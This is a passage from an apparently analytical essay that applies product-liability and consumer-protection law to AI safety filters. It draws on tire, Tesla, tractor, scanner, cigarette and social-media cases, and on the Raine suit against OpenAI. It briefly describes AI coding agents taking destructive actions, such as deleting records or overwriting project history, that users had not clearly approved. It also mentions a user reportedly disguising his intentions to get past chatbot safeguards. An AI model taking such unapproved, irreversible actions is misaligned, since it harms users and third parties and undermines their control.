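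The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is a harder case for the injured person, because the warning was very good and he had seen it. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, a mismatch that can make the tire explode. He thought the sizes matched because he had taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim. A label on the tire showed a worker being thrown into the air and warned users never to combine these sizes or lean over the tire while inflating it. Martinez leaned over the tire while inflating it, and it exploded.

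Martinez argued that Goodrich should have used a different bead, the band of steel wire and rubber that holds the tire to the rim. He didn't claim that the warning was inadequate. One of Goodrich's experts testified that in a mismatch the existing bead could break at 60 pounds per square inch, while a bead wound from a single strand would hold until at least 130. Goodyear had used a single-strand bead in some tires since 1977. Goodrich began using one in some of its tires in 1991, a year after making the tire that hurt Martinez. The jury held Goodrich entirely responsible and awarded $5.5 million in compensation.

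The court voted five to four to uphold the finding of a design defect. It refused to adopt comment j and held that the warning was one factor for the jury to weigh along with the alternative design. In dissent, Justice Nathan Hecht also rejected comment j. He accepted comment l but thought the label had left no significant risk. Manufacturers had made thousands of tires with such a label, and only one other person had ever claimed an injury from mounting one on the wrong rim. He argued that the new bead would only have made an explosion less likely, while following the label would have prevented the accident. He also thought it unfair that careful customers should pay higher prices to compensate careless ones.

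So the judges mostly disagreed about a residual failure rate that nobody had measured. The jury learned of 34 earlier lawsuits over mismatched Goodrich tires, and Goodrich said that 33 of them involved tires without the picture warning. This suggests the warning was effective, but nobody can calculate how effective without knowing how many tires of each kind people had mounted. An AI company that logs what its filter blocks and investigates what it misses could give a court much better evidence.

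In Texas, a plaintiff can't win a design case just by identifying a safer design. Justice Hecht wrote for a majority that the product's risks must also outweigh its utility. The Texas Legislature has placed the burden of proof in design cases on the plaintiff.

### Choice, cost and bystanders

Ausness, in *Danger Is My Business*, argues that safety should sometimes give way to personal autonomy, consumer choice, price and performance. Some people, for instance, would rather buy a cheaper car than pay for side airbags. Requiring more safety raises prices, so poorer buyers may go without or turn to cheaper and more dangerous substitutes. Some manufacturers may leave the market, as makers of childhood vaccines and small aircraft apparently did before Congress intervened. Ausness reads section 2(b) as requiring a company to spend money on safety only while each extra dollar prevents more than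 a dollar of harm.

This argument fits AI best where it concerns optional safety equipment. Ausness thinks manufacturers should be able to offer some safety features as options if they fully disclose the risks and the choices. Claude Code offers such choices. A developer can approve commands by hand, run the agent in an isolated sandbox, use auto mode or turn off the checks. Someone who deliberately chose auto mode over the sandbox is in a weak position to complain that it was less safe. The argument is less convincing for someone who got auto mode by default.

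OpenAI could make a similar argument about GPT-4o, which it kept available after users complained about losing it. But some of those users had become emotionally dependent on the model, so their preference for it may have resulted from the danger rather than from a considered decision to accept that danger.

Consumer choice also doesn't justify harm to people who never chose the product. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car drove through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

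In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, arguing that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator and that the company had told drivers to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have monitored drivers more closely and prevented Autopilot from operating on roads it wasn't designed for. Before the trial, the judge ruled that a driver's failure to read the manual didn't settle whether Tesla's warnings were adequate, according to In Compliance.

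In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable for both a design defect and a failure to warn. It put the harm at $129 million and assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

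The jury seems to have taken the driver's conduct seriously, since it assigned the driver 67 percent of the fault, but Tesla still had to pay for its own share. *Benavides* is weaker evidence than *Martinez* about what happens after a good warning, because the jury also found Tesla's warnings inadequate. *Benavides* is more relevant to people like the client whose records an agent deletes, because a warning to the user gives them no chance to protect themselves.

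### What a lower miss rate would cost

Auto mode's filter has two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block an action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it at greater length and can let it through. Anthropic published error rates for both the first stage alone and the whole filter, so readers can compare the product with a stricter version that uses only the first stage.

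Suppose an agent takes 10,000 checked actions, of which ten are dangerous:

| | Miss rate | Dangerous actions missed | False-positive rate | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed filter | 17% | 1.7 | 0.4% | 40 |
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 0.66 | 8.5% | 849 |

The second stage lets through about 809 harmless actions that the first stage would have blocked, along with about one dangerous action. Removing it would therefore cost about 780 extra false blocks for each miss avoided. If $b$ is the base rate, $\Delta f$ the rise in the false-positive rate and $\Delta m$ the fall in the miss rate, the number of extra false blocks per avoided miss is

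$$\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta m}$$

If one action in 100 is dangerous, the number of false blocks falls to about 77. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it rises to about 7,800. Whether the stricter filter is worth the false blocks could therefore depend on the user.

The 17 percent miss rate is thus partly a choice. Anthropic already had a component that missed only 6.6 percent of the same actions, and it decided to let through some of what that component caught. Whether this was reasonable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false block usually does little, because the agent tries again and, according to Anthropic, usually finds another way. If each one wastes 30 seconds, 780 of them waste six and a half hours. The stricter filter would then be worthwhile if the average missed action did more damage than that. Restoring a deleted branch might take ten minutes, but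 leaking a customer database could do far more damage than the loss of a day's work.

False blocks also add up, because Claude Code hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the first stage alone, false blocks would reach that total after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with about 5,000 for the deployed filter. Developers who wanted the agent to work by itself would have to approve commands again, and paid testers caught fewer than 14 percent of the dangerous ones.

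Some developers would probably turn the checks off. If $q$ is the share who do, and they face the same dangers as everyone else, the overall miss rate becomes $0.066(1-q)+q$. That rate exceeds 17 percent when $q$ is above about 11 percent. About 62 percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or stopped prompts for shell commands, so the stricter filter could plausibly let more dangerous actions through overall.

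These estimates are rough because the gap between the two miss rates comes from only five or six of the 52 dangerous actions Anthropic tested. Avoiding one miss could plausibly mean anywhere from a few hundred to a couple of thousand more false blocks. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on those same 52 actions, so that stage would probably miss more than 6.6 percent of new dangerous actions.

For ordinary coding, adding the second stage seems defensible. But a plaintiff could propose any practicable alternative, not just removing that stage. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. One alternative is to ask the user whenever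 an action is irreversible and consent is unclear. Another is to save a copy before any deletion, which would leave the miss rate at 17 percent but make many of the misses harmless.

Anthropic tried changing the filter's instructions to fix the consent problem but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tested a version that sees only the agent's actions and not the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested. Evidence like this would help Anthropic argue that a lower miss rate wasn't practicable, at least with the methods it tried.

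### The European order of duties

European law is more explicit that design comes before warnings. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products, including software and AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under one of its recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is how much safety the public is entitled to expect. Companies also can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person, so an "at your sole risk" clause in ChatGPT's terms would not defeat a claim under the directive.

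If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts applying the directive must count any failure to do so as one factor toward finding it defective. This could matter a great deal for safety filters, though a company could reply that the product is the chatbot or the coding agent, whose main purpose is something else. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so a developer whose agent deleted a client's records would have to rely on other law.

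The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets an explicit order of priority for controlling risks. Manufacturers must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. Where appropriate, they must then add protective measures, such as alarms, against the risks they can't eliminate. They turn to warnings and training only after that. They must also tell users about any remaining risks, so disclosure is compulsory, but it can't replace the earlier steps.

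Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order of priority for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the remaining risks where appropriate, and give deployers the information they need. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use, along with the relevant metrics. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which for a high-risk system would probably include a weakness in long conversations.

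"Technically feasible" sounds stricter than the American test because, as Ausness points out, a safety feature can be feasible without being worth its cost. Anthropic could clearly run the first stage of its filter alone, but that stage wrongly blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The filter would be less accurate, and it might increase risk if users responded by turning it off. Regulators would still have to weigh the harmless actions it blocks against the harmful ones it misses.

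General-purpose chatbots and coding agents mostly fall outside the high-risk category, and the duties for that category don't apply yet. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028.

### Who decides that a rate is acceptable

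Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all these measures must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who decides this. In practice, the provider decides first, because it runs the risk assessment. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance, although regulators can investigate later.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) criticizes a similar arrangement in the safety frameworks that AI developers write for their most capable models. The developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides which levels are acceptable. Singhal contrasts this with an international safety standard under which tolerable risk depends on society's current values.

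The paper is about how to define safety, and Singhal leaves open whether the frameworks work. It also concerns much larger dangers than a deleted folder. But its point about who decides applies to auto mode, because Anthropic chose the filter, the test and the standard of comparison. Anthropic compared auto mode with running no checks and with careful manual review, while a court applying section 2(b) would compare it with other versions Anthropic could have released. Auto mode could be much safer than no checks and still fail the section 2(b) test.

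It is unclear who should decide instead. A user knows what is in the folder but can't accept a risk on behalf of a client or a stranger. A jury can compare designs, but only after someone has been hurt, and usually with evidence about only one accident. A regulator could set a maximum miss rate in advance, but the same rate could mean frequent accidents in one setting and almost none in another.

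Singhal proposes that developers who keep their practices closed should have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. Developers who register their training and deployment practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognized standard. This would give developers a reason to disclose their practices, but someone would still have to decide how much risk the standard permits.

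Anyone deciding whether a company is responsible needs to know which alternatives it rejected. Because Anthropic published error rates for the first stage of its filter, outsiders can at least estimate the trade-offs of a lower miss rate. OpenAI's August 2025 post contained no comparable figures, so readers couldn't tell how much safer OpenAI could have made long conversations, or how many harmless ones it would have interrupted as a result.

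## Consumer-protection cases on misleading safety figures

Published error rates help outsiders compare designs only if the figures mean what readers think they mean. A company can mislead people with an accurate safety figure as well as a false one. American consumer-protection law covers both, and a government agency can often act before anybody is hurt. Most of the cases concern products other than AI safety filters, but a company could easily make the same mistakes when publishing a filter's miss rate.

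### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the US, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It explained how unfair practices differ from deceptive ones in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), a case about farm tractors.

A company's practice is deceptive if what it says, does or omits is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important enough to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes this importance for explicit claims and for implied claims about safety. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

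A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test is harder to meet than the test for deception because the FTC has to weigh the injury against the benefits. The FTC skips that step for deception because it thinks misleading people never has benefits worth weighing.

An omission can be deceptive when it turns a company's statement into a half-truth. The FTC gives the example of advertisements that promised a specific amount of weight loss without disclosing that hardly anyone loses that much. An advertisement would have the same fault if it quoted only the zero rate from Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and left out the higher rates in the coding tests.

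A company usually can't fix a misleading headline by putting the truth in fine print. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC judges a company's claims by the overall impression they give, and it recognizes that many reasonable people read only the headline. A federal appeals court applied this idea in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006). The defendants had mailed out checks for $3.50, with small print on the back saying that anyone who cashed one was agreeing to pay monthly for internet access. Only about 1 percent of the 225,000 customers they billed ever logged on, so nearly all of them evidently didn't realize they were buying internet access, even though the small print was accurate.

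Research on warnings also supports this, since not everyone who sees a message understands it. If 1,000 people see the headline "stops 99 percent of attacks" and 100 of them read the system card, the other 900 won't learn that the test excluded repeated attempts. Fine print can add detail to a roughly accurate headline, but it can't do much to correct a misleading one.

### A rare tractor fire

International Harvester made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors after 1939 with the fuel tank just above and behind the engine. In ordinary use, the gasoline could get hot enough to boil. If the operator then took off the fuel cap, the sudden drop in pressure could shoot fuel into the air, as high as 20 feet in one of the company's tests. The fuel could soak the operator and catch fire.

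Harvester knew about the pattern by 1955 and received its first report of an injury in 1957. It sent its dealers a bulletin in 1958, but they generally didn't pass such bulletins on to customers. In 1963 it added an instruction to the manuals for new tractors not to remove the cap while the engine was hot or running. It didn't mention there that fuel might shoot out, and owners of older tractors didn't get the revised manuals. In 1980 Harvester finally wrote to about 630,000 customers, describing the danger and offering them a free cap that would prevent it. By the FTC's count, it had known of the hazard for 17 years before notifying customers directly.

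The evidence included more than 90 incidents. Twelve caused significant burns, and one of those was fatal. Over more than 40 years, that was about one injury accident for every 108,000 tractors, or less than 0.001 percent. The FTC thought poor record-keeping had probably hidden some other incidents.

Because the accidents were so rare, the FTC decided that Harvester had not deceived anyone. A seller implies that a product is reasonably fit for use and free of gross safety hazards, but not that it is free of every improbable danger. A tractor with this accident rate was still fit for farm work. Harvester had simply said nothing about the danger when it sold the tractors, which the FTC called a "pure omission". If every pure omission counted as deception, sellers would have to list every fact that some customer might be wrong about, and customers could not find the important ones.

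The FTC still found Harvester's failure to warn customers unfair. The burns were severe, and some left people disfigured or unable to move normally. Harvester's 1980 warning campaign cost about $2.8 million, or roughly $4.40 for each customer it wrote to. The FTC considered that small compared with the injuries an earlier warning could have prevented, and thought a clear sentence in the manual might have been enough.

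Harvester argued that the farmers could have avoided every accident by leaving the cap alone. That was true, but the FTC replied that people can't reasonably avoid a danger unless they also understand why the precaution matters. One farmer had loosened the cap several times a day to stop a hissing noise. Farmers knew to keep flames away from the tank, but they had no reason to expect a geyser of fuel.

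This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Hood v. Ryobi*, in which the court found the warnings adequate even though the labels told users to keep the saw's guards on without mentioning that the blade could fly off. The cases differ, since Hood had received the labels and some of them mentioned serious injury. Still, a company whose instructions omit the reason for a precaution could win a failure-to-warn case and lose an unfairness case over the same words.

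OpenAI's reminder to take a break during a very long chat has the same weakness as the tractor manual, because a user who feels fine and doesn't know why the break matters has little reason to stop.

The FTC's calculation might favor disclosure even more strongly for a chatbot than for a tractor. If a chatbot had 100 million users and injured them at the tractors' rate, about 920 people would be hurt. A company can also show every user a message for far less than $4.40 each. The main drawback is that users who see too many messages stop reading them. Companies therefore have good reason to choose messages carefully, but this is a weak justification for not disclosing a severe failure they know how to describe.

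The FTC didn't order Harvester to do anything. The company had already warned its customers and had stopped making gasoline tractors.

### Performance claims without good evidence

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners meant to find weapons without making people empty their pockets. About half of its business is with schools. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and that they would cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

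Evolv's scanners have the same trade-off as a safety filter with an adjustable threshold. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the complaint as alleging that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that higher settings removed much of their advantage over metal detectors. Schools could choose a setting with fewer missed weapons or one with fewer false alarms, but the marketing promised both.

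An AI company could make this mistake using only accurate figures. It could advertise the hypothetical two-threshold filter with the low threshold's 2 percent miss rate and the high threshold's 1 percent false-positive rate, even though neither threshold achieves both.

A 50 percent "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. If it means half of the students without weapons set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 students would search about 500 every morning. If it means half of the alarms are false, the school would search one innocent student for each one with a weapon. Ferguson calls the figure a false positive rate, which suggests the first meaning.

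The second charge against Evolv concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had presented as the work of a fully independent third party. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and had worked with the center to remove negative information from the report. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the report. The 25-page public version made the scanners look fairly good, but a longer version, released by mistake in response to a public records request, showed that they had detected only 58 percent of knives.

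Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told NBC 5 Chicago that it disagreed with them, and that the FTC had objected to its past marketing but not to the "core efficacy" of its products. The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It also bars the company from making claims about detection or false alarms unless it already has reliable evidence for them.

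Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It claimed the tool was more than 98 percent accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been developed to classify only academic writing, although Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing content. On non-academic AI-generated text, its accuracy was around 53 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

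| Product | Claim | Performance reported | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv scanner, weapons | Detects all weapons | 58% of knives | An outside field test in 2021, not the FTC |
| Evolv scanner, harmless items | Ignores them | 50% false alarms | FTC's allegation about a school that raised the sensitivity |
| Workado detector | Over 98% accurate | About 53% | FTC's allegation about non-academic text |

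Workado also settled, so no court has ruled on these allegations. Even if the detector had been 98 percent accurate on academic essays, the claim would have misled a customer who wanted to check blog posts.

The FTC objected partly because Workado lacked good evidence when it made the claim, so a company can break the rules with a figure that later turns out to be right. The final order, approved 3-0, requires Workado to have evidence for any future claim and to describe it on the same web page as the claim.

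Accuracy can be a poor measure of a safety filter even when good evidence supports the figure. In the invented example, 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The filter classifies about 99 percent of all conversations correctly at the high threshold and 95 percent at the low one. A filter that never blocked anything would classify 99.9 percent correctly and miss every harmful conversation. When harm is rare, a high accuracy rate mostly reflects how many conversations were harmless.

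### Accurate ratings for "light" cigarettes

For about 40 years, American cigarette companies published tar and nicotine ratings from a standard machine test, which the FTC had endorsed in the 1960s. The machine took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A filter pad collected the smoke so that a laboratory could weigh the tar. Every brand went through the same test, and the ratings were accurate and repeatable, but they seriously misled smokers about how much tar they would inhale.

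Because smokers are addicted to nicotine, many who switch to a weaker cigarette compensate by taking bigger or more frequent puffs. Many "light" brands also had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. These holes stayed open in the testing machine, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers.

Mirjana Djordjevic and two colleagues measured the difference in 2000 by recording how 133 smokers puffed and programming a machine to copy them. Smokers of low-yield cigarettes took in about 2.6 times as much tar as the official test indicated, and smokers of medium-yield cigarettes took in about 1.9 times as much.

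The ratings were unreliable even for comparing brands, because the two groups took in different multiples of the rated amount. Suppose a low-yield cigarette is rated at 6 milligrams of tar and a medium one at 12. At those multiples, smokers would get about 15.6 and 22.8 milligrams. A smoker who switched to the low-yield cigarette would expect to halve their tar intake but would cut it by less than a third, even if they smoked no more cigarettes than before. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that decades of such design changes had brought no meaningful benefit to public health.

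The FTC pointed out in 1967 that its cigarette test measured the tar and nicotine a machine collected, not what a person inhaled. That caveat was correct, but people still treated the ratings as a guide to their own exposure. In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its guidance, so companies could no longer assume that it would accept advertising based on the ratings.

A few weeks later, the Supreme Court decided *Altria Group v. Good*. Smokers in Maine had sued Philip Morris under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company knew its "light" cigarettes delivered about as much tar and nicotine as regular ones. Philip Morris argued that its statements were true by the FTC's method and that federal law blocked the suit. The court ruled five to four that neither the federal labeling law nor the FTC's past decisions prevented such a claim. It did not decide whether "light" was deceptive.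 Gladys Kessler, a federal trial judge, had already ruled on that in a separate government case in 2006, finding that the major companies had marketed these cigarettes as less harmful although they knew that smokers would compensate.

AI benchmarks share some of the weaknesses of machine tests for cigarettes. A standard benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, as the smoking machine used fixed puffs, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. A developer can also tune a safety filter to the test, as cigarette makers designed filters that diluted the smoke in the machine. The safety filter's score then improves more than its performance in real use.

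Ordinary users might compensate too. If a developer halves the miss rate and users respond by giving the agent twice as many chances to do damage, just as many dangerous actions will get through. The evidence that smokers compensate is strong, but extending it to users of coding agents is speculative.

The comparison has limits. Nearly all the errors in the tar ratings made cigarettes look better, whereas some AI tests, such as OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations, probably make a product look worse than it is. Also, every smoker wants the nicotine, but most chatbot users aren't trying to get past the filter.

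### What social media companies count

Social media companies have published figures about their safety systems for years, and states have challenged some of these figures in court. The disputes are mostly about denominators, the totals used to calculate percentages.

Meta reports the "prevalence" of harmful content, its estimate of the share of views that went to posts breaking a given rule. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging among other things that it used this figure to make its platforms look safer than they were. Meta had reported that content breaking its rules on suicide and self-injury made up less than 0.05 percent of Instagram views in the third quarter of 2021. The states compared this with an internal Meta survey in which 6.7 percent of Instagram users said they had seen self-harm content in the past week.

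Both figures could be correct. Someone who views 1,000 posts a week at a prevalence of 0.05 percent will see an average of half a violating post per week. If violating posts were spread at random, about 39 percent of such users would see at least one a week. The survey figure of 6.7 percent is much lower, which would make sense if a small group of users sees most of the violating posts. In this example, each user in that group would see seven or eight a week. The comparison is rough because users may have counted posts that didn't break Meta's rules or misremembered the week.

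Whether the prevalence figure misleads depends on what readers use it for. It is a reasonable measure of how much bad content Meta fails to remove, relative to everything people view. But it would mislead a parent who wants to know whether their child is likely to see such content. OpenAI's scores have the same limitation when they give the share of messages that comply with policy rather than the share of conversations that contain a violation.

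In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's own child-safety case against Meta found that the company had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children, Newsday reported. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million; the state had asked for about $2.1 billion. According to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026), the award was the maximum of $5,000 for each violation, which implies 75,000 violations. News reports do not tie the verdict to the prevalence figure, so it shouldn't be read as a finding that the figure was deceptive.

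In August, a judge in the second phase of the case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programs, ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. The judge also ordered Meta to change how its platforms work. Meta disagreed with the March verdict and said it would appeal.

A second, separate New Mexico case concerns privacy, hate speech, violence and misinformation on Facebook. In September 2026, the jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Meta and its executives were willfully deceptive. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* that the jurors counted 2.1 million violations for each of 11 statements that had appeared in major news outlets, and about 1.4 million for each of 15 made through Meta's own channels, such as its newsroom and earnings calls.

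Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge could have imposed nearly $219.5 billion but reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. At that rate, a single statement in the company newsroom cost Meta about $790 million. Meta had objected that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The state's attorney general expects an appeal, so the amount may well change.

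That objection would be strong in most private lawsuits, where the plaintiff usually has to prove harm, but it is much weaker when a government enforces a law against deceptive statements. An AI company therefore can't assume that a misleading safety figure poses no legal risk just because hardly any users read the post containing it.

TikTok publishes removal rates, including the share of removed videos that it found before anyone reported them and the share it removed within 24 hours. In October 2024 more than a dozen attorneys general sued TikTok. Faulty redactions in Kentucky's complaint let Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read passages about internal "leakage" rates, the share of rule-breaking content that TikTok's moderation failed to remove. The rates included 35.71 percent for content that normalized pedophilia, 39.13 percent for physical abuse of minors and 100 percent for content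 that fetishized minors.

A platform can have a high removal rate and a high leakage rate at the same time. Suppose users post 1,000 videos that break a rule. TikTok removes 640 of them, including 627 before anyone complains, and leaves up the other 360. It could report that it found 98 percent of the removed videos before anyone complained, although 36 percent of the violating videos stayed online. The published rate leaves out the videos TikTok never removed, which are the ones a parent would worry about most.

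The leakage rates may come from samples too small to be reliable. The 35.71 percent rate equals 5 out of 14, and the 39.13 percent rate equals 9 out of 23. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but if TikTok checked only 14 videos for the first figure, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13 to 65 percent. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The internal figures are allegations in a lawsuit, and NPR's report doesn't establish that TikTok deceived anyone.

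For a safety filter, the equivalent of TikTok's removal rate would be the share of blocks that happened within a second, or the share that needed no human review. Both could be close to 100 percent for a filter that misses most of the harm. Neither can replace a miss rate, which requires the company to look for cases the filter let through.

### Describing past failures as possible ones

A company can also mislead people by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. The leading American cases on this involve investors rather than consumers, and the courts decided only whether the lawsuits could proceed, not whether the allegations were true.

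In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data to outside apps for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors in an earlier annual report that privacy failures could hurt its business. In two quarterly reports after the discovery, Alphabet told them that these risks had not materially changed. The public learned about the bug from a newspaper in October.

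In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over Alphabet's quarterly reports. It reasoned that describing risks as merely possible can mislead a reasonable investor if some of them have already happened. Alphabet later agreed to settle the case for $350 million.

*In re Facebook* (2023) extended this reasoning. Facebook had warned investors that improper access to user data could harm its business. The investors alleged that it already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it issued the warning. The Ninth Circuit held that the warning could still be misleading because it presented something that had already happened as merely possible. One judge disagreed on this point because Facebook had never claimed to be free of such incidents. The Supreme Court agreed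 to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it.

Other courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit treated such warnings as statements about the future, which give investors no information about whether the problem already exists. This view has some merit, because most people know that a list of risks in an annual report isn't a history of the company. But an investor who reads "no material changes" just after the company has found a three-year leak has clearly been misled.

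The word "may" is common in AI disclosures and often ambiguous. When OpenAI said that parts of the safety training "may degrade" in long conversations, it could have meant that this sometimes happens or that it might happen one day. OpenAI was clearer about the classifiers in the same post, where it admitted that they had let some content through. In its launch notice for auto mode, Anthropic warned only that the classifier "may still allow some risky actions", but in an engineering post that month it described real incidents, which showed that the danger was real.

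A company that has seen a failure in real use can say that it has happened in about as many words as it takes to say that it may happen. Users are probably more likely to make a backup if they learn that an agent has deleted other people's files than if they learn that errors are possible.

### A short test for a safety figure

These cases suggest some questions to ask about any published figure:

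- What is the percentage a share of? TikTok's removal rates are shares of the videos it removed, which leaves out the ones it missed.
- Did the company test the product in conditions like the reader's? Workado's customers mostly weren't checking academic essays, and people don't smoke like machines.
- If the company gives several figures, do they all describe the same version and settings? No setting on Evolv's scanners delivered everything the company advertised.
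- Who designed the test, and could the company remove results it didn't like?
- Has the failure already happened to real users, and does the company say so?

If a fact would change a reasonable reader's decision and the company hasn't put it near the safety figure, the figure is probably misleading, even if it is accurate.

Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate for auto mode does fairly well on these questions, since it comes from real actions and Anthropic also published the filter's false-positive rate. The 0.5 percent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 would fail the second question if another company used it to advertise an app that lacks Anthropic's safeguards.

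## How an admission affects the company that makes it

A company that publishes an honest failure rate, with the important limits next to the number, probably hasn't deceived anyone, but it has given future plaintiffs a dated record of what it knew. A disclosure can therefore serve both as a warning, which helps the company, and as evidence against it, sometimes in the same lawsuit. OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long conversations is a useful example because the lawsuits against the company involve deaths both before and after the statement.

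### Why it matters what a company knew

American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own public statements against it. In a negligence case, foreseeability is much easier to prove if the company had already described the harm. In a California failure-to-warn case based on strict liability, the danger must have been known or knowable when the company distributed the product.

Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety, and a company can't consciously disregard a danger it doesn't know about. The plaintiff must also generally connect the conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. A post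 on the company's official website probably helps the plaintiff make that connection more than an engineer's private message does.

Knowing about a danger isn't malice in itself. A company that found a weakness, warned users and was working on a fix has a decent defense against a claim for punitive damages, and a much better one than a company that found the weakness and did nothing.

### The Raine suit

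Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, and the company published its post the same day. The next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, a spokesperson described the weakness in long conversations as something "we've learned over time".

The statement came more than four months too late to warn Raine. Its value as evidence depends on when OpenAI learned about the weakness. The phrase "over time" suggests that the company knew before August, but not necessarily before April. The family's lawyers can demand internal documents to find out, and can use the statement to decide what to look for.

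OpenAI argued in court that November that Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to TechSpot, which also reports that OpenAI's terms prohibited asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

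In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. The transcripts should help show how often Raine disguised his meaning, which matters because a filter can more easily miss a crisis that a user presents as something else.

The August post makes the defence harder in two ways. In it, OpenAI wrote about people who turn to ChatGPT in acute crises, so it can hardly argue that such use is unforeseeable today, though it can still argue about what it could foresee in April 2025. The post also gives an example of ChatGPT suggesting a hotline and then, many messages later, giving a dangerous answer, which could happen even with more than 100 referrals. The suit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping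 people when they need it most”*, an Ars Technica article. If both counts are right, ChatGPT made roughly one referral for every dozen mentions.

### How later complaints use OpenAI's statements

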